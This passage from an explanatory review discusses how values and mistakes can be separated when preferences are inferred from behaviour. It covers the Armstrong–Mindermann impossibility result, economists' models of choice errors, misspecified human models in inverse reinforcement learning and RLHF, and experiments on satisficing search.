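A program can run the planner in the shortest compatible pair on that pair's reward function to obtain the policy, then build any of the degenerate pairs with a few more instructions. If the shortest pair takes 10,000 bits and the extra instructions take at most c bits, each degenerate pair takes between 10,000 and 10,000 + c bits. Similarly, flipping a pair changes its description length by at most c bits, since flipping it twice restores the original.

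The four pairs are provably compatible with the policy, but whether they are short depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the person's true planner and reward function, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if none of the conversions lengthens any pair by more than c bits, and prove their results for such languages. They argue that c should be small in ordinary languages, where finding the action with the highest reward takes only a loop and a comparison, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable.

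The size of c matters more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. A common way to turn simplicity into probability is to halve a theory's probability for every extra bit. A pair that is 10 bits longer is then about a thousand times less probable, and the probability of one that is 100 bits longer is negligible. In the published reviews from NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer made a related complaint about the draft. The reviewer noted that if c is large, an exponentially large number of pairs count as being among the simplest, so the result shows little without an upper bound on c. The published paper still specifies c only as a number that seems intuitively low enough.

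For orderings, however, reversal need not make the description longer. Writing b, a, c takes as many symbols as c, a, b, and "take the worst" is as short an instruction as "take the best". In Rubinstein and Salant's framework, the degenerate pairs are also easier to exclude than the flipped one. A reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does rewards c on Mondays and a on Fridays, which violates the assumption that the day doesn't affect welfare. A reward of 0 for everything violates the assumption that welfare is a strict ranking, but the reverse of a welfare ordering satisfies both assumptions.

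Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count a program's running time, and find that degenerate pairs can still score well. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table. But splitting the states into two groups and using one degenerate pair for each could still meet that requirement, because it spreads the complexity between planner and reward.

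### The conjecture about reasonable explanations

If the account people would find reasonable were also the shortest by a wide margin, we could still use Occam's razor to select it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is not close to the shortest, but they only conjecture this (Conjecture 9). They don't define "reasonable" formally, since a definition that a computer could apply would probably solve the problem.

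The main argument is that a reasonable account of an agent's values and rationality contains information that the agent's behaviour lacks. Any pair of values and rationality compatible with the agent's policy must contain enough information to reproduce that policy. A pair that also records many judgements about which actions are mistakes must be longer than a degenerate pair that records none, provided these judgements don't follow from the policy.

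Armstrong and Mindermann use anchoring, the tendency of irrelevant numbers to influence people's valuations, to illustrate how detailed judgements about rationality would have to be. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A complete account has to specify the size of the effect for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Opinions about what is rational also vary. In a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that philosophers, economists and computer scientists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and have not found one.

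These arguments support the conjecture but don't come close to proving it. Disagreement about rationality shows that human judgements contain arbitrary elements, but not that a person's actual welfare ordering, if they have one, takes a long program to describe. The draft included a formal result that assumed the extra information exceeded a certain multiple of the constant. The same NIPS reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but raised the paper's score after reading the authors' explanation.

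Some readers dispute the conjecture itself. They argue that the degenerate pairs all contain the policy, and that the shortest way to write down the policy might be to write down the person's real planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. A search through programs in order of length would then find the real pair first. This is possible, but it assumes that the shortest description of human behaviour consists of a planner and a reward function. A description of how the brain works might be shorter and contain neither. Even if the search did find the real pair, its flipped version could be almost as short.

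Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Any scientific theory has rivals that make identical predictions, yet Occam's razor works well enough in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post that defends the paper, responds by comparing general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts. The post accepts that no evidence can ever change the relative probability of the two theories. This is harmless in physics because either theory gives the right predictions. With preferences, two accounts can predict the same behaviour and still recommend very different actions. In an example from a reply below the post, one account treats a person's coffee drinking as a mistake, and another treats their never trying heroin as a mistake. Either account is enough to predict what the person will do, but anyone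 who wants to help them has to choose between the two.

### The economists' version

A parallel result in economics doesn't require irrationality. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) assume that a person always picks the option that makes them happiest from the menu of options they face, but allow happiness to depend on the menu as well as on the choice. They prove that any pattern of choices is then consistent with any menu being the best one for that person.

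To prove this, suppose that on every menu the chosen option gives a happiness of 1 and all the others give 0. Raising the happiness from one menu's chosen option to 2 doesn't change the person's choices, but it makes that menu the best. In the paper's extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. Asking this person to choose between menus doesn't help, because death isn't the only option if they can still choose the menu with cake. Common sense rules out such preferences even though the choices don't.

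Kőszegi and Rabin also note that rationality cannot be observed in choices. Anything a person does can be explained as maximising their happiness or as failing to. A theory that treats some behaviour as rational can even reach all the same welfare conclusions as a theory that treats it as mistaken.

This worries economists who want to allow for mistakes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), by the same two economists, describes the concern that mistakes could become a free parameter that fits any situation. Köszegi and Rabin reply that ruling out all mistakes is also a strong assumption that choices can't confirm. They propose replacing it with weaker assumptions that let economists infer people's mistakes and preferences together.

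Their example in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) involves a woman betting on a coin. After three heads in a row, she has two bets to choose from:

| Bet | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | $85 | $120 |
| Rejected | $120 | $90 |

With a fair coin, the rejected bet is better, because both bets have the same chance of paying $120, but the rejected one pays $90 otherwise and the chosen one pays only $85. After three tails she makes the mirror-image choice, and with no previous flips she takes the better bet. If she wants more money and doesn't care how the coin lands, her choices reveal the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is due after a run of heads.

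This mistake can help reveal her taste in fruit. After three heads, she would rather have four apples on heads and four oranges on tails than five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges instead of apples, which means she prefers oranges. An economist who insisted that she was rational could say that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads, but would then learn nothing about which fruit she likes.

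### Where the restriction comes from

Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises needed to separate values from rationality normative assumptions. These are assumptions about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational, that observation of the person can't supply. In probabilistic terms, an observer who wants to know how well a reward function explains a policy has to calculate

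P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum is over planners. The term P(p) says how probable each planner is before the observer sees any behaviour. Without it, the calculation can't begin. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

People judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions. In the betting example, one such assumption is that the woman wants more money. This rules out the reversed explanation, in which she wants to lose money and always acts against her own wishes. To draw a conclusion about oranges, the observer must also assume that she reasons about fruit bets as she does about money bets.

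The necessary assumption could instead concern what goes on inside the person. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the two compare hands. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Both explanations fit her action, but their reward functions are exact opposites.

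If we could read the procedure she follows, we might see whether it uses the cards or Bob's manner. We would still have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. We could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but this helps only if we assume she pursues her aims competently then.

Once an observer has justified a restriction, inference can proceed. Theorem 1 allows every planner, including one that ignores what the person wants, so it doesn't refute a method that starts from a limited D. In the party example, the ranking Centre, Left, Right still follows from the assumption of small assessment errors. But an observer can't tell from the reports that small errors are a better explanation than their reversed form, so the reason for preferring them must come from elsewhere.

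A weak restriction on the mistakes people can make may not be enough to guide a decision. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetic and would commit to this now if she could, but asks for anaesthetic when labour begins. If she underestimated the pain, we should respect her later choice. If she lacked the self-control to follow a plan she still endorses, she would be better off committing to it in advance. Both explanations assume an ordinary, recognisable mistake, but they give opposite advice. Köszegi and Rabin recommend looking for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently.

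## Learning rewards from people whose biases are modelled wrongly

A system that uses inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a planner, just as Rubinstein and Salant's observer has to assume a distortion function. It then looks for every reward function that the assumed planner p would turn into the observed policy π:

{R : p(R) = π}.

Here the candidates are reward functions instead of orderings. Since actions have consequences over time, the assumed planner also has to specify how the person weighs the future and what they expect each action to lead to. Any difference between the assumed planner and the real one in these respects is a misspecification.

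How much a wrong model of bias matters depends on what the inferred reward function is for. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an engineer who only wants a machine to imitate an expert can use any reward function that produces good imitation. But someone who wants to know what the expert wants needs the correct one.

### Noisily rational choice

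The simplest planner is perfect optimisation. A more forgiving one is Boltzmann rationality, under which people take better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, if they act optimally from then on. The number β measures rationality. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they approach perfect choice. For a single choice between a and c, the formula becomes

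P(a) = e^(βR(a)) / (e^(βR(a)) + e^(βR(c))).

If a is worth 1, c is worth 2 and β = 1, the person takes c about 73% of the time.

Now suppose a website always lists a first, and the first position adds 2 to an option's apparent value. Option a then seems to be worth 3, so the person takes a 73% of the time. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality and doesn't know about the position effect calculates

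R(a) − R(c) = (1/β) ln(P(a)/P(c)) ≈ 1,

and concludes that a is better by 1, when c is better by 1. More data only makes the observer more confident. After 100 choices, 73 of them for a, the assumed planner makes the data about 10²⁰ times as probable if a is better by 1 as if c is.

Changing β wouldn't help, because any positive β changes the size of the inferred gap but not its direction. If the order were randomised so that each option came first half the time, the person would choose c about 61% of the time, and the observer would correctly rank c above a, though by 0.45 instead of 1. Boltzmann rationality allows for random errors, but not for a bias that consistently favours one option.

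### Inferring a named bias together with the preferences

One early response was to write a known bias into the planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers the $110 but switches to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

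In one of the paper's examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started, so her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers, unless she set out for the café without foreseeing that she would give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues call such a person naive. A sophisticated person, such as Beth, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

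Their system starts with a probability for each combination of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, randomness and type of planning, and updates these probabilities together as it observes actions. For Alice, it inferred that she was either choosing very randomly or naive. If she was naive, she must have preferred the café to the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

Beth may have chosen her route to avoid doughnuts. But if a noodle shop along it was closed and she might not have known, she could have been heading there instead. These explanations imply different preferences, and the system kept both as possibilities.

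In a third example, someone went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long route to the café once. The system assigned a 59% probability to this person preferring the café, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Both figures are close to 50%, and their agreement shows only that the system's inferences somewhat resemble those of onlookers. Evans and colleagues say that finding a standard other than human judgement is a priority for later work.

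Modelling the right kind of discounting may still not be enough. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of hyperbolic discounters generally reveals too little about their reward function to identify the best policy for them.

Some biases, however, make behaviour more informative. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of a driver merging onto a road. A far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, so an observer who knows about the short-sightedness can infer that the driver likes speed. The inconsistent party rankings were more informative than consistent ones for a similar reason.

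Chan and colleagues used simulated people, because checking inferences about real people would require already knowing their reward functions. In 20 small random environments, an observer that correctly modelled a person's irrationality could infer their rewards better than if the person were perfectly rational. This happened at some strength for all but one of the kinds of irrationality they tried. But when the observer treated a biased person as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength could still give better inferences than assuming noisy rationality.

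### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias can also mislead an observer. Suppose a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* to explain why they tried to learn the planner from data.

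They needed extra assumptions to do so. The first was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's flipped planner and reward function, so they added one of two further assumptions:

- **Known rewards:** the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. The system learns the planner from these and then uses it to infer rewards in other tasks.
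- **Near-optimality:** the person plans fairly well. The system starts with a planner trained to imitate optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together.

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. They simulated six kinds of demonstrator, each with and without noise: one optimal, two hyperbolic discounters (one naive and one sophisticated), one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident. The learned planner was a neural network that approximates a standard planning algorithm.

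They scored each method by planning optimally for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The table averages their published scores over the six demonstrators in each group.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network, optimality assumed | 87% | 47% |
| Network, Boltzmann rationality assumed | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
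| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Network, learned without that start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning algorithm, optimality assumed | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard planner. But Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. Their figures support this for demonstrators without noise, where the exact algorithm did best in all six cases despite ignoring the demonstrators' biases. With noisy demonstrators, it fell far behind the learned planners.

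Predictive accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing a method, because the network that learned without a near-optimal start predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, less than any other method. In new grids, it predicted the optimal demonstrator's actions 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the same method with a near-optimal start. The exact algorithm predicted 26%, partly because several actions are often equally good, but acting on its inferred rewards earned 98% of the maximum for that demonstrator.

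For real people, the first assumption is doubtful too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that someone may use different rules of thumb in different tasks, and so have different biases.

### Which errors leave the inferred reward usable

Some misspecification is unavoidable. As Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would require answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. In practice, we need to know which errors make the inferred preferences seriously wrong.

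In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate suppose that the system has unlimited data. The person's real planner g turns the true reward function R* into a policy, and the system, which assumes a planner f, finds some R′ that explains the policy:

f(R′) = g(R*).

They ask when R′ is guaranteed to have the same best policies as R*, and when it is guaranteed to rank all policies in the same order. They consider a third common planner, maximum causal entropy, under which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

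| Assumed planner | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | none | none |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong weight on the bonus |

An observer who assumes that a person chooses optimally will be uncertain about the person's full ranking of policies even when the assumption is true, because optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how the person ranks inferior policies.

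Assuming Boltzmann rationality is much safer if the observer only needs to identify the best option. In the website example, the position effect was harmful because it made the worse option the more likely choice. If it had added only 0.5 to a's apparent value, the person would still have chosen c about 62% of the time, and the observer would have ranked the two options correctly. With more options, a bias can distort the order of the others even if the best one still ranks first.

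No standard planner tolerates an error in the discount factor γ, the number by which the person multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. The reason is a change to the reward function known as potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s and Φ assigns any number to each state. Suppose γ = 0.90, and Φ is 1,000 for being in a café and 0 elsewhere. The change adds 900 to the reward for entering the café and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it a step later. At the moment of entering, the later loss is worth 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so the two amounts cancel and behaviour stays the same.

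An observer who assumes γ = 0.90 therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function contains these amounts. But if the person's real discount factor is 0.91, the amounts don't cancel, and including them by mistake makes each visit seem 10 points worse. If Φ is a thousand times larger, each visit seems 10,000 points worse. The observer's estimate can be badly wrong however small the error in γ.

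Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how far an inferred reward function is from the true one on a scale where 0 means that the two rank all policies identically and 1 means that one reverses the other's ranking. If the observer is at all wrong about the discount factor, or about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which Skalse and Abate describe as very large.

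They also show that a tiny difference in behaviour can correspond to a large difference in rewards. If someone chooses option *a* over option *c* 50.1% of the time, a Boltzmann observer infers that *a* is slightly better. A bias of 0.2 percentage points would reverse that ranking. On their scale this is a complete reversal, because the scale ignores the strength of preferences. However, confusing two options that the person values almost equally may do little harm.

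These results concern what can be guaranteed, and they cover strange reward functions as well as ordinary ones. A strange one might assign a café visit an enormous gain followed by an enormous loss, which few people want. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer who excludes such reward functions may avoid some of the worst cases. But the observer has to be sure that the true reward function isn't among those excluded.

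### When a better model of the person helps

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, although they first prove a pessimistic theorem. When actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed planner's predictions while the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. To prove this, they construct a person whose bias affects exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, a coincidence they consider unlikely in practice.

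Their positive result describes the reward function by a list of parameters, θ. Let θ* be the true values and θ̃ the values that best fit the data under the assumed planner. On average over possible data sets,

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between real and assumed behaviour).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and here it is averaged over the situations the person encounters. If a better model of the person halves the divergence, the limit on the squared error halves too.

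The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, a further rise must not make it more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where this fails, though it seems natural because making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't lead anyone who has switched from vanilla to switch back.

Hong and colleagues also derive a limit for people who discount the future more than the observer thinks, and it shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor. This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of reward parameters fits the data best. That assumption excludes the café problem, in which many reward functions fit equally well.

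The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, it allows a squared error of about 8.9/c. If the reward is a single parameter between 0 and 1, the squared error can't exceed 1, so the limit is only informative when c is greater than about 8.9.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring the error in a learned reward function by squared distance. Multiplying every reward by a large number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but moves the reward function far from the original. Conversely, a reward function with very small values is close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

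Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. Ten people played, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then moved the assumed planner step by step from near-optimal play towards this policy. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed planner got closer to the policy.

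This result is encouraging, but the test was favourable because the task had one unknown parameter and each step moved the model directly towards the players' actual behaviour. A researcher who corrects one bias but leaves another may not move the model so directly towards people's actual behaviour.

### Biased feedback on language models

Boltzmann rationality is now widely used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns scores that explain their comparisons under the Boltzmann formula. The language model is then trained to produce answers with high scores.

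The people who compare answers are open to the same influences as other choosers. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that the order and wording of options, irrelevant numbers, and decoys like camera C can affect stated preferences. It also cites work suggesting that people may form a preference only when asked for it.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary from one comparison to the next. The method uses a second language model to assess whether a cognitive bias is likely to have influenced a comparison, and adjusts β so that suspect comparisons count for less. Horter and colleagues report that this produced a more rational model even when the training data were strongly biased.

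The website example shows how such a method can work. Suppose 100 comparisons list a first and 73 of them favour a, while another 100 are free of the position effect and 73 of them favour c. If β = 1 for every comparison, the two groups cancel out, and a and c get equal scores. If the judge flags the first group and β falls to 0.1 for those comparisons, c scores about 0.87 higher than a, close to the true gap of 1.

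The judge therefore has to recognise which comparisons are biased, and this requires its own assumptions about how people go wrong. Reducing β also can't correct a bias that affects every comparison. If all 200 comparisons listed option a first and 146 favoured it, lowering β to 0.1 for all of them would increase a's inferred lead from about 1 to about 10, because a less rational person would need a larger difference in value to choose option a that often.

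## Evidence that can test an assumed mechanism

Choices alone can't show whether a person is an alphabetical satisficer who prefers c to a or someone who prefers a to c but makes small assessment errors, but watching the person choose might. On Fridays, the satisficer takes a without looking at c, while someone who makes assessment errors looks at all three options and misjudges them. Evidence other than the choices can therefore support an assumed mechanism, although each kind of evidence requires a further assumption.

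### Recording how people search

Caplin and Dean (2011) point out in *Search, choice, and revealed preference* that, without extra assumptions about search, any final choices are consistent with satisficing. Lecture slides from Columbia University explain why. If a person always searches in the same order and has a fixed threshold, satisficing makes the same predictions as picking the best option. If the order can change every time, satisficing fits any choices, because whatever the person took may have been the first good enough option they saw. Rubinstein and Salant make satisficing testable by fixing the order and letting only the threshold vary, so their conclusions depend on how people actually search.

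A record of what someone looked at allows a more direct test. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, sets out two predictions. A satisficer should take the last option they looked at, unless they looked at everything. The value of the best option they have seen so far should also predict whether they keep looking. In the Monday and Friday puzzle, a record showing that the person always examined c before taking a on Fridays would count against alphabetical satisficing.

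Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, recorded how people's provisional choices changed as they searched. Students at New York University chose among sums of money written out in words as strings of additions and subtractions. Each list had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option took three or seven operations to work out. The students had up to two minutes and could change their selection at any time. They were paid according to their selection at a random moment, and learned which moment only after the round ended. This gave them a reason to switch whenever they found a better option. The main experiment covered 1,066 lists and 76 students.

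If students worked out one option at a time and kept the best, each new selection should have been worth at least as much as the last. For 68 of the 76 students, selections followed this pattern more closely than at least 95% of simulated random selections did. Caplin and colleagues then estimated the value at which these students stopped searching:

| Options on the list | Threshold, three operations | Threshold, seven operations |
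|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

When choosing among ten options, each written as a sum with three operations, a student would typically stop after finding one worth $12, but with forty such options would keep looking. These thresholds for stopping predicted whether students would stop or continue about 86% of the time for the simpler sums and 78% for the harder ones, compared with 50% for random guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time fitted poorly, because students who found a valuable option early stopped early.

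These results support satisficing but complicate Rubinstein and Salant's version, in which the threshold must stay the same across all menus within a frame. If the threshold rises with menu length, a person's choices can violate WARP even within a single day.

The results on search order are also mixed. About 53% of the students clearly searched from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In another experiment, with simple and complex options on the same list, 11 of 21 students tended to start with the simple ones. An observer who assumed that everyone read from the top would therefore be wrong about many people and, as shown earlier, assuming the wrong reading direction can reverse the conclusion about a and c.

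We can learn little from the experiment about what people do without recall, because every option stayed on the screen. To apply its results to ordinary choices, we also have to assume that recording the search doesn't change it. Students failed to find the best option 33.7% of the time in an ordinary version of the task, 39.5% with a two-minute limit, and 43.6% when a random moment determined their payment. The time limit explains part of the difference, but the payment rule seems to have affected choices too.

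### Tasks with a known right answer

In the arithmetic task, the experimenters knew which option was best, assuming only that students wanted more money. They could therefore observe the distortion by comparing students' choices with the true ranking, instead of inferring both the ranking and the distortion from the same choices.

This let Caplin and colleagues test a rival explanation, that students looked at every option but miscalculated. To fit the choices from lists of 40 three-operation sums, the errors had to have a standard deviation of about $3.50, although the average option was worth only $4. Even then, the model predicted too few failures. For lists of 40 seven-operation sums, it predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time. It also predicted more switches to worse options than students made.

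Calculation errors still seem to have contributed. When the sums had seven operations, the researchers would have had to discard about 14–18% of selections to make the rest consistent with moving only to better options. An observer who allowed for satisficing but not for errors could rule out someone's true ordering because of one wrong sum.

Knowing the value of every option also shows whether the students' thresholds were sensible. Suppose examining one more option costs k in time and effort. The best threshold r is the value at which the expected gain from another option equals that cost:

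∫ (z − r) dF(z) = k,

where z is the value of the next option, F is the distribution of values, and the integral covers values above r. The length of the list doesn't appear in the equation, so the best threshold should be the same for 10 options as for 40.

In the ordinary version of the task, the estimated threshold for three-operation sums rose from $10.05 with 10 options to $16.38 with 40. Given the experiment's distribution of values, the lower threshold is optimal if examining an option costs about 32 cents, and the higher one if it costs about 6 cents. The sums were equally hard in both cases, so a difference in cost can't easily explain the change. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where looking at more options helps people learn what is available. Students didn't need to do this in the experiment, because the instructions gave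 them the distribution of values.

To use these findings elsewhere, an observer must assume that people choose the same way when there is no stated objective. Even within the experiment, thresholds changed with the length of the list and the difficulty of the sums, so an observer can't take a threshold from one task and apply it to another. The way people searched may have changed too. Top-to-bottom searchers had selected the best of the options they should already have passed in about 92% of cases with three-operation sums, but in about 58% with seven-operation sums.

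Choosing a holiday or a job, unlike adding numbers, also requires people to decide what they value. *A Satisficing Choice Model* studies choices closer to these by fitting a satisficing model to records of how people searched and chose among products. Records like these can show where a person stopped looking, but without a known right answer they can't show whether the person missed something better.

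### Changes in price

Price changes might reveal what people overlook without an experiment. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, studies people who can either buy a good or keep their money. Each person considers the good only if its price is below a personal attention threshold, and buys it if they consider it and think it worth the price. Thresholds vary, but everyone has the same income and preferences. The share of people who buy at price p is therefore

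q(p) = 1 − G(p) if the good is worth more than p, and 0 otherwise,

where G(p) is the share of people whose threshold is p or lower.

The key condition is that some people consider the good at every price. They stop buying only when the price reaches what the good is worth to them. Since everyone has the same preferences, the lowest price at which nobody buys is what the good is worth to everyone.

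For example, suppose 70% of people buy at $1, 50% buy at $2, and 30% buy just below $4, but nobody buys at $4. Under the key condition, the good is worth $4. If the price rises from $1 to $2, the 50% who keep buying lose $1 each, and the 30% who never bought lose nothing. The other 20% stop buying and lose $3 each, because they give up a good worth $4 that they used to buy for $1. They would have been better off paying $2, but the higher price made them overlook the good.

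The sales figures can't confirm the key condition. If the good were worth $6 and the last 30% all stopped considering it at $4, sales would be identical, but each person who stopped buying after the rise to $2 would have lost $5. Without the condition, Patel can establish only that these people lost at least $3.

The assumption of identical preferences matters even more. In Patel's numerical example, the share of people who buy falls steadily from everyone at a price of zero to nobody at $3, so a third of people stop buying if the price rises from $1 to $2. If they are fully attentive and value the good at between $1 and $2, each loses less than $1. If they all have the same preferences but limited attention, each loses at least $2. Patel proves that his model can reproduce any sales pattern generated by a standard model of rational buyers whose tastes differ and whose choices don't depend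 on income.

Patel's model can still be tested, because it implies that, at a given price, the same share of people should buy at every income level where anyone buys. It also has some support from evidence other than sales data. Patel cites a survey experiment in which a high price affected which smartphones about half of the students considered, but this doesn't show that the students all valued the phones equally. Patel's application to a price rise is theoretical, and he acknowledges that it involves judging one person's welfare partly from other people's choices. He suggests checking the results with experiments where possible.

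### Using better choosers as a benchmark

Researchers can also find people who probably choose well and use their choices as a guide to what others want. Goldin and Reck cite studies that use experts, identified by their occupation, experience or familiarity with the subject. Goldin and Reck's own benchmark is the group who would choose the same option whatever the default.

The conclusions this benchmark supports depend on its size. In the pension data, consistent employees who prefer to enrol make up 49.1% of the workforce, so most employees prefer enrolment if more than about 2.5% of those who follow the default do. In the privacy example, the corresponding group is only 40% of customers, so most customers prefer sharing only if more than 40% of those who follow the default do. The choices don't show whether that is true.

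The main objection is that good choosers may want different things from other people. A mechanic is a good judge of used cars but can also repair an old one cheaply, so the mechanic's decision to buy one doesn't show that an equally informed customer would want it. Goldin and Reck compare this problem to judging a programme by the people who chose to join it. Adjusting for age and pay, as they did with the pension data, helps only if any remaining differences between the groups are unrelated to preferences.

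Experts can also make mistakes. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) discusses research comparing doctors' judgements with statistical predictions. A 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that statistical methods did better even when doctors had more information about the patient. This casts doubt on using doctors' choices as a benchmark, but it doesn't prove that patients would be better off if doctors always followed a formula. Manski and Sheshinski point out that the studies compared predictions of illness and didn't measure how well the resulting treatment suited each patient's preferences.

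### Separating preferences from mistakes in a population

Manski and Sheshinski also warn that choice data rarely reveal both what the members of a population prefer and how often they choose against their preferences. A government that wants to restrict people's choices for their own good needs to know both, and whether people with certain preferences make more mistakes.

Suppose that 60% of people choose a and 40% choose c, and that everyone has the same chance e of choosing the option they like less. If s is the share who prefer a, then

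s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = 0.6.

The table shows four combinations of s and e that satisfy this equation, and the share of people who would get the option they prefer under three policies.

| Chance of a mistake | Share who prefer a | Free choice | Everyone gets a | Everyone gets c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| 20% | 67% | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 100% |

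The choices are the same in every row, but each of the three policies is best in at least one row. Asking everyone again would help if mistakes were random, because people would sometimes contradict themselves, but not if the same people made the same mistake every time.

Knowing how well each option works for the population may not show whether free choice is better than requiring one option, either. Manski and Sheshinski describe a planner who knows how many people would benefit from each of two treatments, but not which people would benefit or how well they would choose. If treatment A works for 60% and treatment B for 50%, at least 10% must benefit from both. If the overlap is exactly 10%, everyone benefits from at least one treatment. Free choice would then help everyone if they all chose correctly, but only the 10% who benefit from both if everyone else chose the wrong treatment. The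 planner therefore knows only that free choice would help between 10% and 100% of people, while requiring A would help 60%.

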